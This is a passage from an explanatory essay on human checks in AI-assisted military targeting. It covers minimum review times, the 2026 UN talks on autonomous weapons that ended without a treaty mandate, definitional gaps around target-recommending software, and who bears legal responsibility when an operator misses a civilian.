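Separate minimum checks for different kinds of attack would be more useful than one minimum for every weapon. Half a minute would be far too long for missile defence and far too short for a list of people's homes. A reviewer could also spend all of that time studying the evidence against the target and never look for civilians, so the minimums would be especially useful if they covered the target's surroundings, for example by setting how recent the last picture must be.

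### The UN negotiations

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. Its latest review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, and those opposed included the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which argued that existing law already covers the technology.

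The conference instead told a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Its Swiss president defended this as a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, though JURIST describes them as supporting or open to negotiating one. No instrument exists yet, so the talks have not set how much time operators must have, how much work they can be given or how much of the scene they must be able to see.

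A future instrument might not cover the systems that raise the most doubt about human approval. The experts' working text of June 2026 defines an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator, which excludes software that only recommends targets. Sari also notes the objection that a weapon could be excluded merely because a person approves the machine's proposals without scrutiny. To avoid this, Sari proposes that states examine which parts of target selection people actually perform.

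The US directive has a similar gap, because it governs weapon systems. CSIS argues that the United States should treat the software-driven sequence from detection to attack as a weapon system itself. That could bring targeting software under the directive, but it would not by itself add a check for civilians.

### Who is responsible for a civilian nobody noticed?

An operator who failed to notice a civilian will rarely be criminally liable. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, launching an excessive attack is a war crime only if the attacker knows that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. An operator who never saw the civilian lacks that knowledge. The state may still be responsible for failing to take feasible precautions, even if nobody intended harm.

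An operator can be at fault without committing a crime. Sari cites Britain's military manual, under which responsibility for precautions extends from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers who have some discretion over the attack. An operator who ignores a colleague's warning, or notices a shape and decides not to look again, has made a choice, but blame is harder to justify for an ordinary lapse of attention. Most of the soldiers who watched the alley footage missed the woman with the parcel. If most trained people would miss a pedestrian in the same conditions, punishing one of them is unlikely to prevent another pedestrian's death.

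More of the responsibility falls on commanders, because they can know that operators miss rare events, particularly when busy. They also decide how many targets each operator handles and whether someone else watches the surroundings. A commander who ignores this predictable risk has less excuse than an operator whose attention lapses, although a junior commander may have no control over staffing or equipment.

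Designers usually do not plan or decide on particular attacks, so Article 57 seldom applies to them directly. They can still be at fault for a confusing display, or for claiming without proper tests that their software protects civilians. But a company that builds a truck detector to a force's specification is not at fault merely because the detector ignores pedestrians. The force chose to buy it, and the Protocol requires member states to review the legality of new weapons. An officer who later lowers the detector's confidence threshold helps decide what the force attacks, and so arguably shares the duty to verify targets.

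Often several people could have prevented a civilian's death, and each may have assumed that another had checked the area. A military force can reduce that risk by assigning one person to check the surroundings before each strike and recording when that person last looked. Investigators would then know whether that person missed the civilian, had no suitable image of the area or had too little time to look.
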